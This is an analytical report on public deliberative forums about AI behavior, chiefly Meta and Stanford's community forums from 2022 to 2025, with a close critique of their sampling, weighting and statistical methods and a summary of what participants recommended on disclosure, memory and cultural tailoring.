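# Public deliberations on AI behavior: what Meta's forums, Taiwan's assemblies and citizens' assemblies recorded, and how far it can be reused

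## What public forums on AI behavior are and which have been held

A public forum on AI behavior is an event at which ordinary people learn about an AI system, discuss it and state how they think it should behave. The questions tend to be practical, such as whether smart glasses should record a street scene without asking the wearer, or how much an AI agent (a system that takes actions for a user, such as buying or booking) may do before it needs approval. Meta, the owner of Facebook, began holding forums of this kind in 2022, at first about its social media and virtual reality products. Other companies, governments and universities have since held their own. The largest drew more than 6,000 people from 32 countries, and one of the smallest had 40 residents of one American county.

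### Why developers and governments ask

Companies usually present forums as a way to help them make decisions that have no technically correct answer. Meta announced its program in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) as a new way to decide "some of the most difficult questions we face across our technologies." Under Meta's criteria, a suitable topic is significant, poses real dilemmas, and has several possible solutions that affect a whole area of governance rather than a single product.

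The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input on AI, worries instead about who currently makes the decisions. In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, its staff argue that market incentives among a few firms cannot set a public vision for the technology, and that policy is too slow and its tools too coarse to fill the gap. They add in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies are already deploying agents and so settle many questions about how much leeway an agent should have by default. The group went to developers first for this reason, as Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* recounts, though it took no funding from them.

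Governments have their own interest in these forums because they write the rules. Taiwan joined the group's work in May 2023. In *Alignment Assemblies*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says it aimed to reach a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI. The cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time.

Kris Rose, a visiting fellow at Georgetown University who works at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that Americans want action on AI but trust neither the federal government nor technology executives to manage it, and that public input could rebuild some of their legitimacy. However, a company could also improve its standing by holding a forum and then ignoring the answers. Participants seem aware of this risk. After Meta's first forum, the Behavioural Insights Team, the British consulting company that ran it, reported that a clear majority wanted Meta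 to use similar processes again, provided it acted on their recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

### How deliberation differs from an opinion poll

An ordinary poll records the opinions people already have, which may be poorly informed on an unfamiliar subject. One person's view has so little effect that he or she has little reason to study the trade-offs, which political scientists call "rational ignorance." James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, proposed Deliberative Polling as a remedy in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organizers poll a random sample, give its members balanced information and time to debate, and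 then ask the same questions again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would conclude if it had the same chance to learn. Researchers call such an opinion a considered judgment.

Meta's November 2025 forum on AI glasses illustrates the difference. Before the event, 54.7% of the American participants opposed glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture, 18.2% supported them, and 13.3% had no opinion or gave no answer. Afterwards, opposition rose to 72.7%, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), while support hardly changed, at 16.0%. In net terms, nearly all of the new opposition came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. A poll taken on the first day would have found majority opposition, but much less than there was after the forum.

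By the end, participants had learned what the terms meant and heard the arguments, but most still knew little about how the technology works. The share who could pick out an accurate description of "frontier AI," meaning the most advanced current systems, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. Only 13.4% knew what kind of data large language models (the systems behind chatbots) use, compared with 12.0% before. Participants also reached their judgments after deliberating, which most people who later buy the glasses, or walk past them, have not done.

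### Four formats

Organizers have used several formats, and the format determines what a later reader inherits.

In a **deliberative poll**, organizers recruit a sample, usually of several hundred people, to mirror a population. Participants take a survey, study briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talk in small groups, question experts, and take the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating. In Meta's forums, the small groups have eight to ten members and meet by video on a Stanford platform, where software manages the speaking queue and nudges quiet participants to talk. Participants write the questions for the experts, but the organizers write the proposals. The results are percentages and average ratings, before and after deliberation, for statements with fixed wording.

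A **citizens' assembly** is smaller and slower. The organizers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the wider population, and the members meet for several days. In the model used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, members hear from experts and interested parties, weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators, and draft recommendations in their own words. The public authority then responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons. Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on its own use of AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Because members write the recommendations, they can raise concerns that the organizers did not foresee, but the results are harder to compare with those of other forums.

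A **recurring dialogue** is an online survey, repeated at intervals with new samples, in which participants write open answers and vote on each other's. The main example is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. It recruits participants through Prolific, a service for online studies, and each session takes them between 15 and 60 minutes. Some questions return in every round, and the results go into an open dataset. Participants have little time to study a subject in depth, but the repeated questions can show how opinion changes.

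An **alignment assembly** is a public deliberation, run by any procedure, that is meant to bring AI into line with collective values. The Collective Intelligence Project began using the term in 2023, and Taiwan's digital ministry adopted it. The project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes one in which about a thousand Americans helped write a "constitution," a list of behavioral principles on which the developer Anthropic then trained a model. Another assembly considered how the Creative Commons foundation should respond when developers train AI on works under its licenses.

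The labels overlap, so an event's title is a poor guide to its method. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė distinguishes twelve models, including the citizens' assembly and the deliberative poll. The Behavioural Insights Team called Meta's first forum a set of "online citizens assemblies," although it ended in a vote on four options drafted by the organizers. The safest way to identify a forum's method is to check who wrote the final wording.

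### The forums since 2022

Meta's first forum was about climate posts, not AI. It asked what the company should do about posts that may mislead readers but contain no claim that fact-checkers can debunk. Computing's *Facebook experimenting with user participation in its moderation rules* dates it to February through April 2022. Three groups, totaling 257 Facebook users from five countries, heard briefings over three days and voted. All three preferred that Meta inform users, for example by labeling such posts. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' reach because they thought this would stifle discussion. The Behavioural Insights Team acknowledged that it had not told participants how well each option was likely to work, and that some of them had trouble telling a false claim from a misleading one.

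The second forum, in December 2022, was far larger. It concerned bullying and harassment in the "metaverse," Meta's term for shared virtual reality spaces, especially in members-only spaces, where the case for privacy is stronger. Participants from 32 countries deliberated in 23 languages and rated 56 proposals. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®* puts their number at more than 6,300, while Meta gives 6,488. Support for giving platform owners access to video capture in members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for punishment was lower. Even for spaces with repeated bullying, it reached only 43% for removing the space and 45% for banning its creator from making new ones. The forum used AI mainly to moderate the video discussions, but Meta kept the design almost unchanged for its later forums on chatbots and agents.

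The November 2025 forum on wearables took that design to AI glasses. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* counts 550 participants, 300 in the United States and 250 in India. The full reports have slightly more: 319 Americans and, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), 261 Indians, or 580 together. In both countries the most popular arrangement was for the user to control when the glasses process the surroundings and to have them capture only on command (85.5% in the United States and 81.2% in India after deliberation). The countries parted over anything more automatic. Glasses that work out what to capture but ask permission first had the support of 76.1% of Indians and 46.0% of Americans. For glasses that capture without asking, the figure was 39.4% in India against 16.0% in the United States. (The Indian figure appears as 29.4% in the running text of the report,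 but only 39.4% fits the other numbers in its table.)

In India, 74.1% of participants supported letting governments set the rules for public places, compared with 38.9% in the United States. But participants rated each statement separately, and 71.4% of those in India also supported letting people decide for themselves. The "slight preference" for government that Meta reports in India is therefore a difference of 2.7 percentage points between the two levels of support, and participants did not have to choose between the options. For workplaces and schools, about 80% in each country thought the institution should decide.

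These are the main forums, in order of date where a single date applies.

| Date | Organizer | Places | Participants | Guiding question | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2022 | Meta, Behavioural Insights Team | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | What should Meta do about misleading climate posts that fact-checkers cannot debunk? | Vote on four set options |
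| December 2022 | Meta, Stanford, Behavioural Insights Team | 32 countries | More than 6,300 | How far must platform owners act against bullying in virtual reality? | Ratings of 56 proposals, before and after |
| 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic | United States | About 1,000 | What behavioral principles does the public want AI to follow? | Written principles for training a model |
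| From May 2023 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Collective Intelligence Project | Taiwan | Several events | What does the public need from AI, and which risks does it see? | Findings for policymakers and developers |
| October 2023 | Meta, Stanford, Behavioural Insights Team | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? | Ratings, before and after |
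| October 2024 | Meta, Stanford | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should AI agents personalize their help and interact with users? | Ratings, before and after |
| Repeated rounds | Collective Intelligence Project | Worldwide, online | New sample each round | Varies, with some questions in every round | Open dataset |
| November 2025 | Meta, Stanford | India, United States | 550 (580 in the full reports) | How will expectations of privacy change as wearables spread, and who should set the rules? | Ratings, before and after |
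| November 2025 | Stanford, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft | India, United States | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and where do they see most value in them? | Ratings, before and after |
| By October 2026 | Snohomish County | Washington State | 40 | How should the county government use AI? | 35 written recommendations |

Sources number Meta's forums inconsistently, so dates are the only reliable way to tell them apart. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta treats the climate forum as a pilot and the metaverse forum as its "first full" one. That makes the October 2023 forum the second, which matches the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, but Democracy Technologies calls it the third. One Stanford text calls the October 2024 forum Meta's third, while another calls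 it the second on generative AI.

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced a 2026 edition of the Industry-Wide Forum, the November 2025 forum on agents, with more companies taking part. But the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page for a symposium scheduled for July 2026, lists only the 2025 edition, and nothing public as of early October 2026 confirms that a second has taken place.

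### The problem of reuse

The organizers want their results to last. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* gives the Industry-Wide Forum's goal as informed opinion "that can provide durable steers in this rapidly evolving space," and Meta expects a forum to influence several decisions over a long period. But each forum covered the products of its day. Meta's 2023 participants discussed chatbots. A year later, Meta asked the next group about agents because generative AI had "moved beyond AI chatbots," according to the Stanford lab's April 2025 *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Opinions about how a chatbot should talk may not help a developer decide what an agent should be allowed to buy.

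Public opinion also changes over time. After deliberating, 54.4% of American participants in the October 2023 forum thought that AI had positive impacts on their lives, compared with 47.2% in November 2025. In India, the figure was about 83% in both 2024 and 2025. Each forum had a different sample, so part of the American decline may reflect who took part.

The wearables forum also asked participants to rate the three statements about capture again, this time for a world ten years on in which people commonly wear AI glasses. The answers hardly changed, and 82.6% of Americans and 79.2% of Indians still wanted the user in control. This is mildly encouraging for reuse, but the same people answered both versions, and they were guessing about a future they had been told little about beyond how common the glasses would be. In the discussions, many expected technology to handle autonomous operation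 better by then, and their support for it often depended on safeguards such as settings they could choose. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum set similar conditions when they discussed medical and financial tasks. A developer who wants to apply such an answer to a later agent needs the participants' reasons as well as the percentages, to know whether they objected to the task itself or to the lack of safeguards in the agents of 2025.

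## Checking who took part and how opinions were measured

A forum's percentages are only worth reusing if they describe more people than the few hundred who attended. For Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the recruitment figures and the control group's ratings of the proposals. Outsiders can therefore redo much of the arithmetic, which makes this forum a good one to practice on.

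### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

For the baseline survey, the polling company YouGov interviewed about 4,000 adults in each of four countries. It asked all of them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions, and whether it could pass their email addresses to Stanford. About a third said yes. YouGov divided these people into a treatment group, which was invited to the event, and a control group, which was not. Stanford does not state whether the division was random. After the event, on 28 and 29 October, YouGov surveyed both groups again.

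| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Control group at the start | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
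| Control group completing both surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

The 1,545 participants are 38.9% of the people YouGov invited, but only about 9.5% of those it interviewed. The interviewees had already selected themselves once by signing up for YouGov's opt-in survey panels. This falls short of the "random, representative sample" in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's general description of the method. *Navigating the Future of AI*, the results announcement from Stanford CDDRL, the research center that houses the lab, refers to "scientific samples."

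People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in them than other people are. About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the event. Meta offers participants help with technology, internet access and childcare, which removes some practical obstacles but does not address a lack of interest.

Stanford's figures are slightly inconsistent. The text gives 3,897 Spanish interviews and the table gives 3,987. Only the second number fits the total and the Spanish participation rate of 10.4%, so two digits were probably swapped. The text also says 399 Germans and 413 Spaniards completed the second survey, four fewer than the participants in the table. These four may have attended without answering it. The American control group has 238 members in the recruitment table and 244 in the results tables. None of this changes a finding, but one table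 gives the share of Spanish participants with higher education as 5880.0%, so it is worth recomputing a figure before relying on it. Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed the event, put attendance at "over 800," which is close to the combined target of 200 per country. Actual turnout was nearly double that target.

### Whether participants resembled the people who stayed away

Stanford checked for self-selection by testing what it calls attitudinal representativeness. It compared how participants and controls rated the proposals before the event, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). If the people who took part held unusual opinions, the two groups' ratings should differ.

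Participants and controls differed by a statistically significant amount on only three of the 36 proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, but on 13 in Germany. The largest German gap was on letting informed users do as they like with a chatbot, including having a romantic relationship with it. Controls rated this 4.83 on average and participants 3.77. Stanford notes that both averages are on the opposed side of the scale, and that the two groups in Germany never took opposite sides of a proposal.

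This is good evidence about one hurdle, the step from accepting the idea to attending. It tells us nothing about the earlier hurdles, because YouGov drew the control group from the same 5,476 people who had expressed interest, so the comparison leaves out the 10,868 who had not. A stronger test would compare the participants' first answers with those of everyone in the baseline survey, if YouGov asked all of them about the proposals.

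Readers can still estimate how much error self-selection might cause. It is roughly a group's excess share of the sample multiplied by the gap in opinion between that group and everyone else. If the sample has 20 percentage points too many chatbot users, and users support a proposal by 20 points more than non-users, support in the sample is about 4 points too high. According to Stanford, users and non-users generally held similar views and moved closer together during the event, which would keep the error small on most proposals. But American users and non-users were much further apart on romantic relationships and humanlike design, so the error could be larger on those topics.

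### The weekend

Participants received an information pack of about 50 pages and could also watch the briefing as a video. The Behavioural Insights Team created the educational materials and ran the forum, which Meta sponsored. An advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts. There were two sessions of about three hours, one on how chatbots should give guidance and the other on how they should interact with people. Each ended with questions to a panel of six experts. The four countries had 166 small groups in total, with about nine people in each.

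Stanford's standard procedure brings the sample together in one place and gives each group a trained moderator. In this forum, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform replaced the moderator. The software manages the speaking queue, limits each turn to 45 seconds and prompts quiet members. It also introduces each topic with a video and a recorded voice, transcribes the conversation live and flags remarks that may be offensive. Near the end, it helps the group draft its questions for the experts.

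Automation helps the research because every group gets the same treatment and no moderator can nudge the discussion toward a conclusion. It also makes large forums affordable. But the observer from Democracy Technologies saw many people sit in silence until their 45 seconds ran out because they did not realize they could give way to the next speaker. Some kept their cameras off and contributed nothing, despite repeated prompts. Such people count as having deliberated if they complete the second survey. The platform records how long each person speaks, so Stanford could check whether people who spoke changed their minds differently from those who stayed silent, but its published tables do not separate the two groups.

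A one-sided briefing would be a more serious fault, because it could push every group in the same direction. Readers can check for this directly by reading the briefing materials, which should be public under Stanford's standard procedure. They can think of the best objection to a proposal and see whether the materials include it, stated in a way that people who hold it would accept. It also helps to know who wrote the materials and who could veto them.

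The results offer an indirect check on the briefing, since one slanted toward the sponsor should move opinion toward the sponsor's interests. The October 2023 results were mixed. Participants in all four countries became more hostile to chatbots that use past conversations without informing the user, a shift that a company selling chatbots would be unlikely to want. But the share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, by between 4.1 and 8.8 points. Stanford gives no control group figures for that question, so the rise could have come from the briefing, the discussions or something else that month. Some participants had also tried a chatbot in the meantime, with the share of American participants who had ever used one rising from 59.5% to 71.3%.

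Stanford also quizzed participants on facts from the briefing. The share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to state something false as if it were true) rose from 34.0% to 49.6% among Americans and from 25.3% to 32.7% among Brazilians. The answer was in the materials, so about half of the Americans and two thirds of the Brazilians either had not read it or did not remember it.

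### Weighting and sampling error

After the second survey, YouGov used a method called raking to weight the answers so that each national sample matched its population on age, gender and education. Suppose 60 of 100 participants are women, but only half the population is. Each woman gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each man 50/40, or 1.25. If the men in the sample have more schooling than the women, giving the men more weight makes the sample look too educated, so the program then adjusts the weights for education. That disturbs the gender balance slightly, so the program repeats both adjustments until the sample matches on both.

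The effect can be large for an underrepresented group. Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants, or 7.7%, had no more than primary education, but a later table comparing participants with controls puts their share at 21.7%. Stanford does not say whether either figure is weighted, but weighting probably explains the difference. If so, each of these 26 people counted 2.8 times on average. The control group's share in the same table is 13.2%, although raking both groups to the same target should have made their shares equal. Anyone who plans to rely on the Brazilian results should ask for the weights.

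Raking cannot correct for anything outside its list of traits. It assumes that a 30-year-old woman with a degree who attended thinks like one who did not. If she attended because she likes chatbots, changing her weight only changes how many women like her the sample represents. For this reason, Stanford's statement that the results are weighted "and therefore" generalizable to each country's population is too strong.

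Chance adds an error of its own, and a standard formula gives its size. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the 393 Americans and a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/393), or 4.9 percentage points either way. A view reported at 52% could therefore be held by a minority of the population.

The true margin of error is wider for two reasons. First, unequal weights give a sample the precision of a smaller one. If the Brazilian education figures above reflect weighting, weighting by education alone gives the 336 participants the precision of about 264, and the margin grows from 5.3 to 6.0 points. Second, participants in the same small group influence each other, so their final answers are not independent. With nine people in a group and an illustrative correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the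 American margin would grow from 4.9 to about 5.8 points. Neither adjustment accounts for self-selection, because the formula assumes a random sample.

### What the control group adds

Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons that have nothing to do with deliberation. There may be news about AI, or people may think harder about a question after seeing it once. The control group was exposed to these influences too, so Stanford subtracts its change from that of the participants. The result is called a difference in differences:

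effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use past conversations to offer the best experience, even if the user is not informed. American participants rated it 5.11 before the event and 4.15 afterwards, while the controls, who never attended, went from 5.14 to 4.77. Ratings fell by 0.96 among participants and by 0.37, more than a third as much, among controls, so the effect of attending is −0.59. Stanford gives −0.595, presumably from unrounded figures.

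| Country | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference in differences | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.148 | Yes |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 | No |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.491 | Yes |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.595 | Yes |

The German results show why the control group's change needs to be subtracted from the participants' change. German participants lowered their rating by 0.91, which Stanford's before-and-after table marks with three asterisks, its highest level of significance. But the German controls also lowered theirs, by 0.45, and the difference between the two drops is not significant.

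The method assumes that without the event the participants would have changed as much as the controls did. This is most plausible when the two groups start out alike, and in Germany they often did not. The largest German effect, 1.009, was on whether chatbots should take their information mainly from the user's national organizations. Participants rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while controls fell from 6.02 to 5.49, so more than half of the effect comes from a fall among people who received no briefing and joined no discussion. Part of the effect may be regression to the mean, in which a group that happens to answer unusually high or low the first time tends to move back toward the average the second time. Regression can't explain all of it, because the two groups ended up in reverse order, but the estimated size of the effect is not very reliable.

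Attendance also complicates the comparison. Turnout in the treatment group was 38.9%, while 73.8% of the control group completed the second survey. Even if YouGov did assign people at random, those who gave up a weekend to attend may differ from those who filled in another questionnaire.

### The level of support and the change in support

A developer choosing how a chatbot should behave mostly needs the level of support after deliberation, which shows what participants preferred once they had heard the arguments. To find out whether ordinary polls mislead, someone would need to know how much support changed beyond any change in the control group, since this shows whether the event altered participants' opinions.

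A proposal can have majority support even when deliberation barely changes opinions about it. American participants' average rating for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, without romance, was 7.50 before deliberation and 7.55 after, and the difference in differences was not significant. At the end, 72.8% supported the limit. Stanford rightly argues that such an opinion is also a considered judgment, because participants still held it after hearing the counterarguments.

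A large rise in support can also occur without a significant effect of deliberation. American support for confining an entertaining chatbot to its persona rose from 42.7% to 58.3%, while the share answering "do not know" fell from 23.5% to 12.9%. The control group's average rating also rose, and the difference between the two groups' changes was 0.28 points on the 10-point scale, which was not significant. The 58.3% therefore describes participants' views after deliberation, but it doesn't show that deliberation added nearly 16 points of support. Stanford published only average ratings for the control group, so readers cannot calculate the difference in percentage points.

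Self-selection affects estimates of the level of opinion and of the change in opinion differently. If participants like chatbots more than other people do, and by the same amount in both surveys, subtracting one result from the other removes that bias from the estimate of change. The full bias remains in the level, which is the number a developer most wants to reuse, and no control group drawn from the same volunteers can reveal it.

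### Many tests on the same people

Stanford counts 38 proposals on the agenda, and its comparison with the control group covers 36. If deliberation had no effect, about one test in 20 would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold, or about two in a country with 36 tests.

Stanford found 11 significant differences in differences in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. The total of 30 out of 144 tests is far above the seven or so expected by chance, so deliberation very probably changed some opinions. The American result is less convincing by itself, because four or more false positives in 36 tests would occur about one time in ten if the tests were independent.

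One remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.14% for each country. Only four of the 30 results have the three asterisks that guarantee they pass: one in Brazil, two in Spain and one in Germany, which is the doubtful result on national organizations.

Replication is a better guide here, because each country held a separate deliberation. Ratings for using past conversations without informing the user fell relative to the control group in all four countries, significantly in three. Ratings for using them when users know about it and can see and delete their history rose relative to the control group in all four, again significantly in three. Four separate samples are unlikely to agree this way by chance. An effect that appears in one country with a single asterisk, such as the American shift toward citing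 only peer-reviewed science and major news outlets, should count as tentative until someone replicates it.

### Four countries and many subgroups

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists a single "Representative Sample: 1,545." Stanford recruited participants in each country independently and asks readers to treat the event as four deliberations. The combined 1,545 people do not represent any population, because Meta chose the countries and each contributed between 336 and 414 participants regardless of its size.

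Pooling countries can also produce a figure that doesn't describe any of them. When the question was whether chatbots should use data such as a person's online activity to personalize their answers, final support was 65.0% in Brazil, 58.5% in Spain, 43.4% in the United States and 32.1% in Germany. The pooled figure is 49%, which suggests an evenly divided public. A naive margin of error for the pooled sample would be only 2.5 points, so this misleading figure would also seem more precise than any of the national figures.

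Splitting the samples further has the opposite problem, because some of the groups are very small. Stanford reports that Spaniards with no more than primary education were 30 to 40 percentage points less favorable than other Spaniards to chatbots that put predictable answers first. That group was about 1% of the Spanish sample, or four people, according to Stanford's table of participants. The equivalent American group had 11 people.

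The subgroup "percentages" are probably average ratings multiplied by ten. Stanford reports initial support for humanlike chatbots as 59.9% among Brazilian men and 52.7% among Brazilian women, but 47.5% for the whole Brazilian sample, which is impossible when men and women make up the whole sample. The average rating in Brazil was 5.64 out of 10, almost exactly midway between 5.99 and 5.27, the two subgroup figures divided by ten. If so, a 20-point gap between men and women in that part of the analysis is a gap of two points on the rating scale, and it can't be compared with the whole-sample percentages.

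## What the Meta and industry forums recommended as chatbots became agents

Participants in each successive forum judged a more capable kind of product. The October 2023 forum covered chatbots, which mainly answer questions, and the October 2024 forum covered agents. By the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab was describing agents as systems that "reason, plan, and act on behalf of users."

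For 2023, Stanford published percentages for every proposal, before and after deliberation. The public summaries of the two later forums mostly describe in words which options participants preferred, so they usually don't show how strong those preferences were.

### Telling people that they face a machine

In 2023, participants chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports these shares before and after deliberation:

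| Frequency of notice | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every reply | 28.0% → 27% | 19.9% → 12% | 21.6% → 6% | 33.6% → 19% |
| Periodically, such as every few questions | 18.5% → 22% | 26.6% → 35% | 29.4% → 43% | 27.2% → 37% |
| When the user first registers | 37.3% → 43% | 47.3% → 49% | 39.3% → 45% | 30.4% → 39% |
| Never | 11.9% → 4% | 4.2% → 3% | 5.2% → 5% | 5.5% → 3% |

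Most participants in the United States and Spain still wanted disclosure, despite the declines in the top row. Each participant could choose only one frequency, and gains in lower rows matched those declines. The share of Americans who wanted repeated notices of either kind fell only from 60.8% to about 56%, and in the other three countries it moved by less than two points. After deliberation, between 92% and 96% of participants in each country wanted some form of notice, but no single frequency had a majority in any country.

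CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary of the 2024 results, reports that participants also preferred agents that are open about the tasks they complete and that tell users when the agents are picking up on emotional cues. Participants also wanted people to learn about AI before using it. In 2025, participants "consistently prioritized being informed when interacting with an AI agent," according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

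Notice at registration was the most popular choice in all four countries in 2023, but it does not reach a stranger whom an agent contacts on its user's behalf. The 2023 forum covered one version of this problem, in which a chatbot helps its user with a human relationship. Depending on the country, 18.3% to 29.0% of participants supported such help if the other person did not know about it, and 52.1% to 61.6% supported it if the other person knew. Stanford then asked participants to place themselves on a scale between these two positions, and 63.1% to 71.1% chose the side that favored telling the other person. The 2024 participants, in five different countries, also found this kind of help more acceptable when the other person knew.

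### Memory and personal data

The 2023 forum tested several versions of the same data practice, some with safeguards and some without, which makes it possible to estimate how much support each safeguard adds. The table shows the share in favor before and after deliberation.

| Proposal for chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user does not know | 41.6% → 30.2% | 33.7% → 24.7% | 44.9% → 37.9% | 43.7% → 34.0% |
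| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78.0% → 77.6% | 77.0% → 74.4% | 73.1% → 84.4% | 67.2% → 74.5% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | 77.4% → 83.4% | 78.2% → 81.4% | 74.6% → 87.8% | 67.3% → 78.0% |
| Use other data, such as online activity | 69.6% → 65.0% | 32.6% → 32.1% | 56.5% → 58.5% | 46.6% → 43.4% |
| Use other data, such as online activity, with permission | 83.9% → 83.2% | 58.6% → 58.4% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 67.7% → 70.6% |
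| Prioritize standardized replies that use no personal data | 51.0% → 61.2% | 49.4% → 57.0% | 52.7% → 57.2% | 59.0% → 64.6% |

Telling users about the memory makes by far the biggest difference. After deliberation, support was 40 to 50 points higher when users knew about it, and the ability to see and delete the history added another three to seven points. A company that announces the memory still has reason to offer deletion. In Germany and the United States, opposition to the version with deletion was about a third lower than to the version with notice alone (9.1% in both countries, against 13.7% and 14.3%). Deletion seems to matter most to people who are still uneasy after being told about the memory.

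But consent doesn't make every kind of data equally acceptable. In Germany, 74.4% supported using past conversations if the user knew, but only 58.4% supported using online activity if the user gave permission.

Majorities in all four countries also favored standardized replies that use no personal data, which looks inconsistent with their support for personalization. Some participants must have favored both. In the United States, at least 35% did, since 64.6% favored standardized replies and 70.6% favored personalization with permission. Stanford interprets this to mean that people accepted personalization if users switch it on, but did not want it as the default. This fits the numbers, although no proposal put it in those words.

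In 2024 the forum discussed defaults directly. CDDRL reports that participants preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than having memory on by default or being asked for consent only once. They also liked reminders that the agent can personalize their experience. These preferences are more specific than anything from 2023, when "permission" could have meant agreeing once at the start.

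Stanford and Meta word the main finding on memory differently. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported such agents "as long as" these are in place. Stanford's wording implies that people would accept memory without safeguards but prefer it with them, while Meta's makes the safeguards a condition. The 2023 results are closer to Meta's version. Opponents of memory without notice outnumbered supporters in every country that year, by 9 points in Spain and by 37 in Germany, but none of those countries took part in 2024.

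### Cultural tailoring

The 2023 participants distinguished facts from perspectives. For factual information, 65% to 84% approved of globally recognized authorities such as the World Health Organization, and 51% to 69% approved of the user's national organizations.

The important condition for perspectives was respect for human rights. One proposal was that chatbots should draw on the user's national organizations regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups. Another was that chatbots should draw on these organizations but exclude perspectives that are inconsistent with fundamental rights or marginalize people. The table gives the results for both, the equivalent pair for local organizations, and three other proposals.

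| Where chatbots should get perspectives | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National organizations, whatever their record | 53.5% → 43.7% | 28.3% → 30.0% | 34.5% → 34.4% | 35.3% → 38.7% |
| National organizations, with a human rights exception | 53.4% → 61.3% | 57.5% → 70.4% | 59.5% → 68.1% | 51.4% → 62.4% |
| Local organizations, whatever their record | 45.8% → 45.9% | 24.9% → 27.1% | 33.1% → 29.2% | 32.5% → 40.5% |
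| Local organizations, with a human rights exception | 58.3% → 56.7% | 57.1% → 68.0% | 54.5% → 64.2% | 50.2% → 63.3% |
| International organizations, even against local or national views | 70.0% → 62.4% | 64.5% → 62.7% | 47.1% → 55.1% | 52.0% → 54.8% |
| The country that created the chatbot | 72.4% → 77.4% | 41.4% → 51.4% | 38.7% → 47.9% | 44.6% → 57.7% |
| Local media and national guidance, even against the maker's values | 66.6% → 62.3% | 67.5% → 71.2% | 68.8% → 75.2% | 58.3% → 64.0% |

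The human rights exception added between 11 and 41 points. The results do not provide a rule for conflicts. Majorities of Americans supported drawing on local organizations within the limits of human rights and drawing on international organizations where these contradict local views. Participants rated the proposals one at a time, so they never had to choose between them.

The later forums favored cultural tailoring more clearly. In 2024, participants preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardized ones, and participants in both countries did so again in 2025. Majorities had favored standardized replies in 2023, but "standardized" then meant using no personal data. In the later forums it meant behaving the same way in every culture, so the later preference does not reverse the earlier one.

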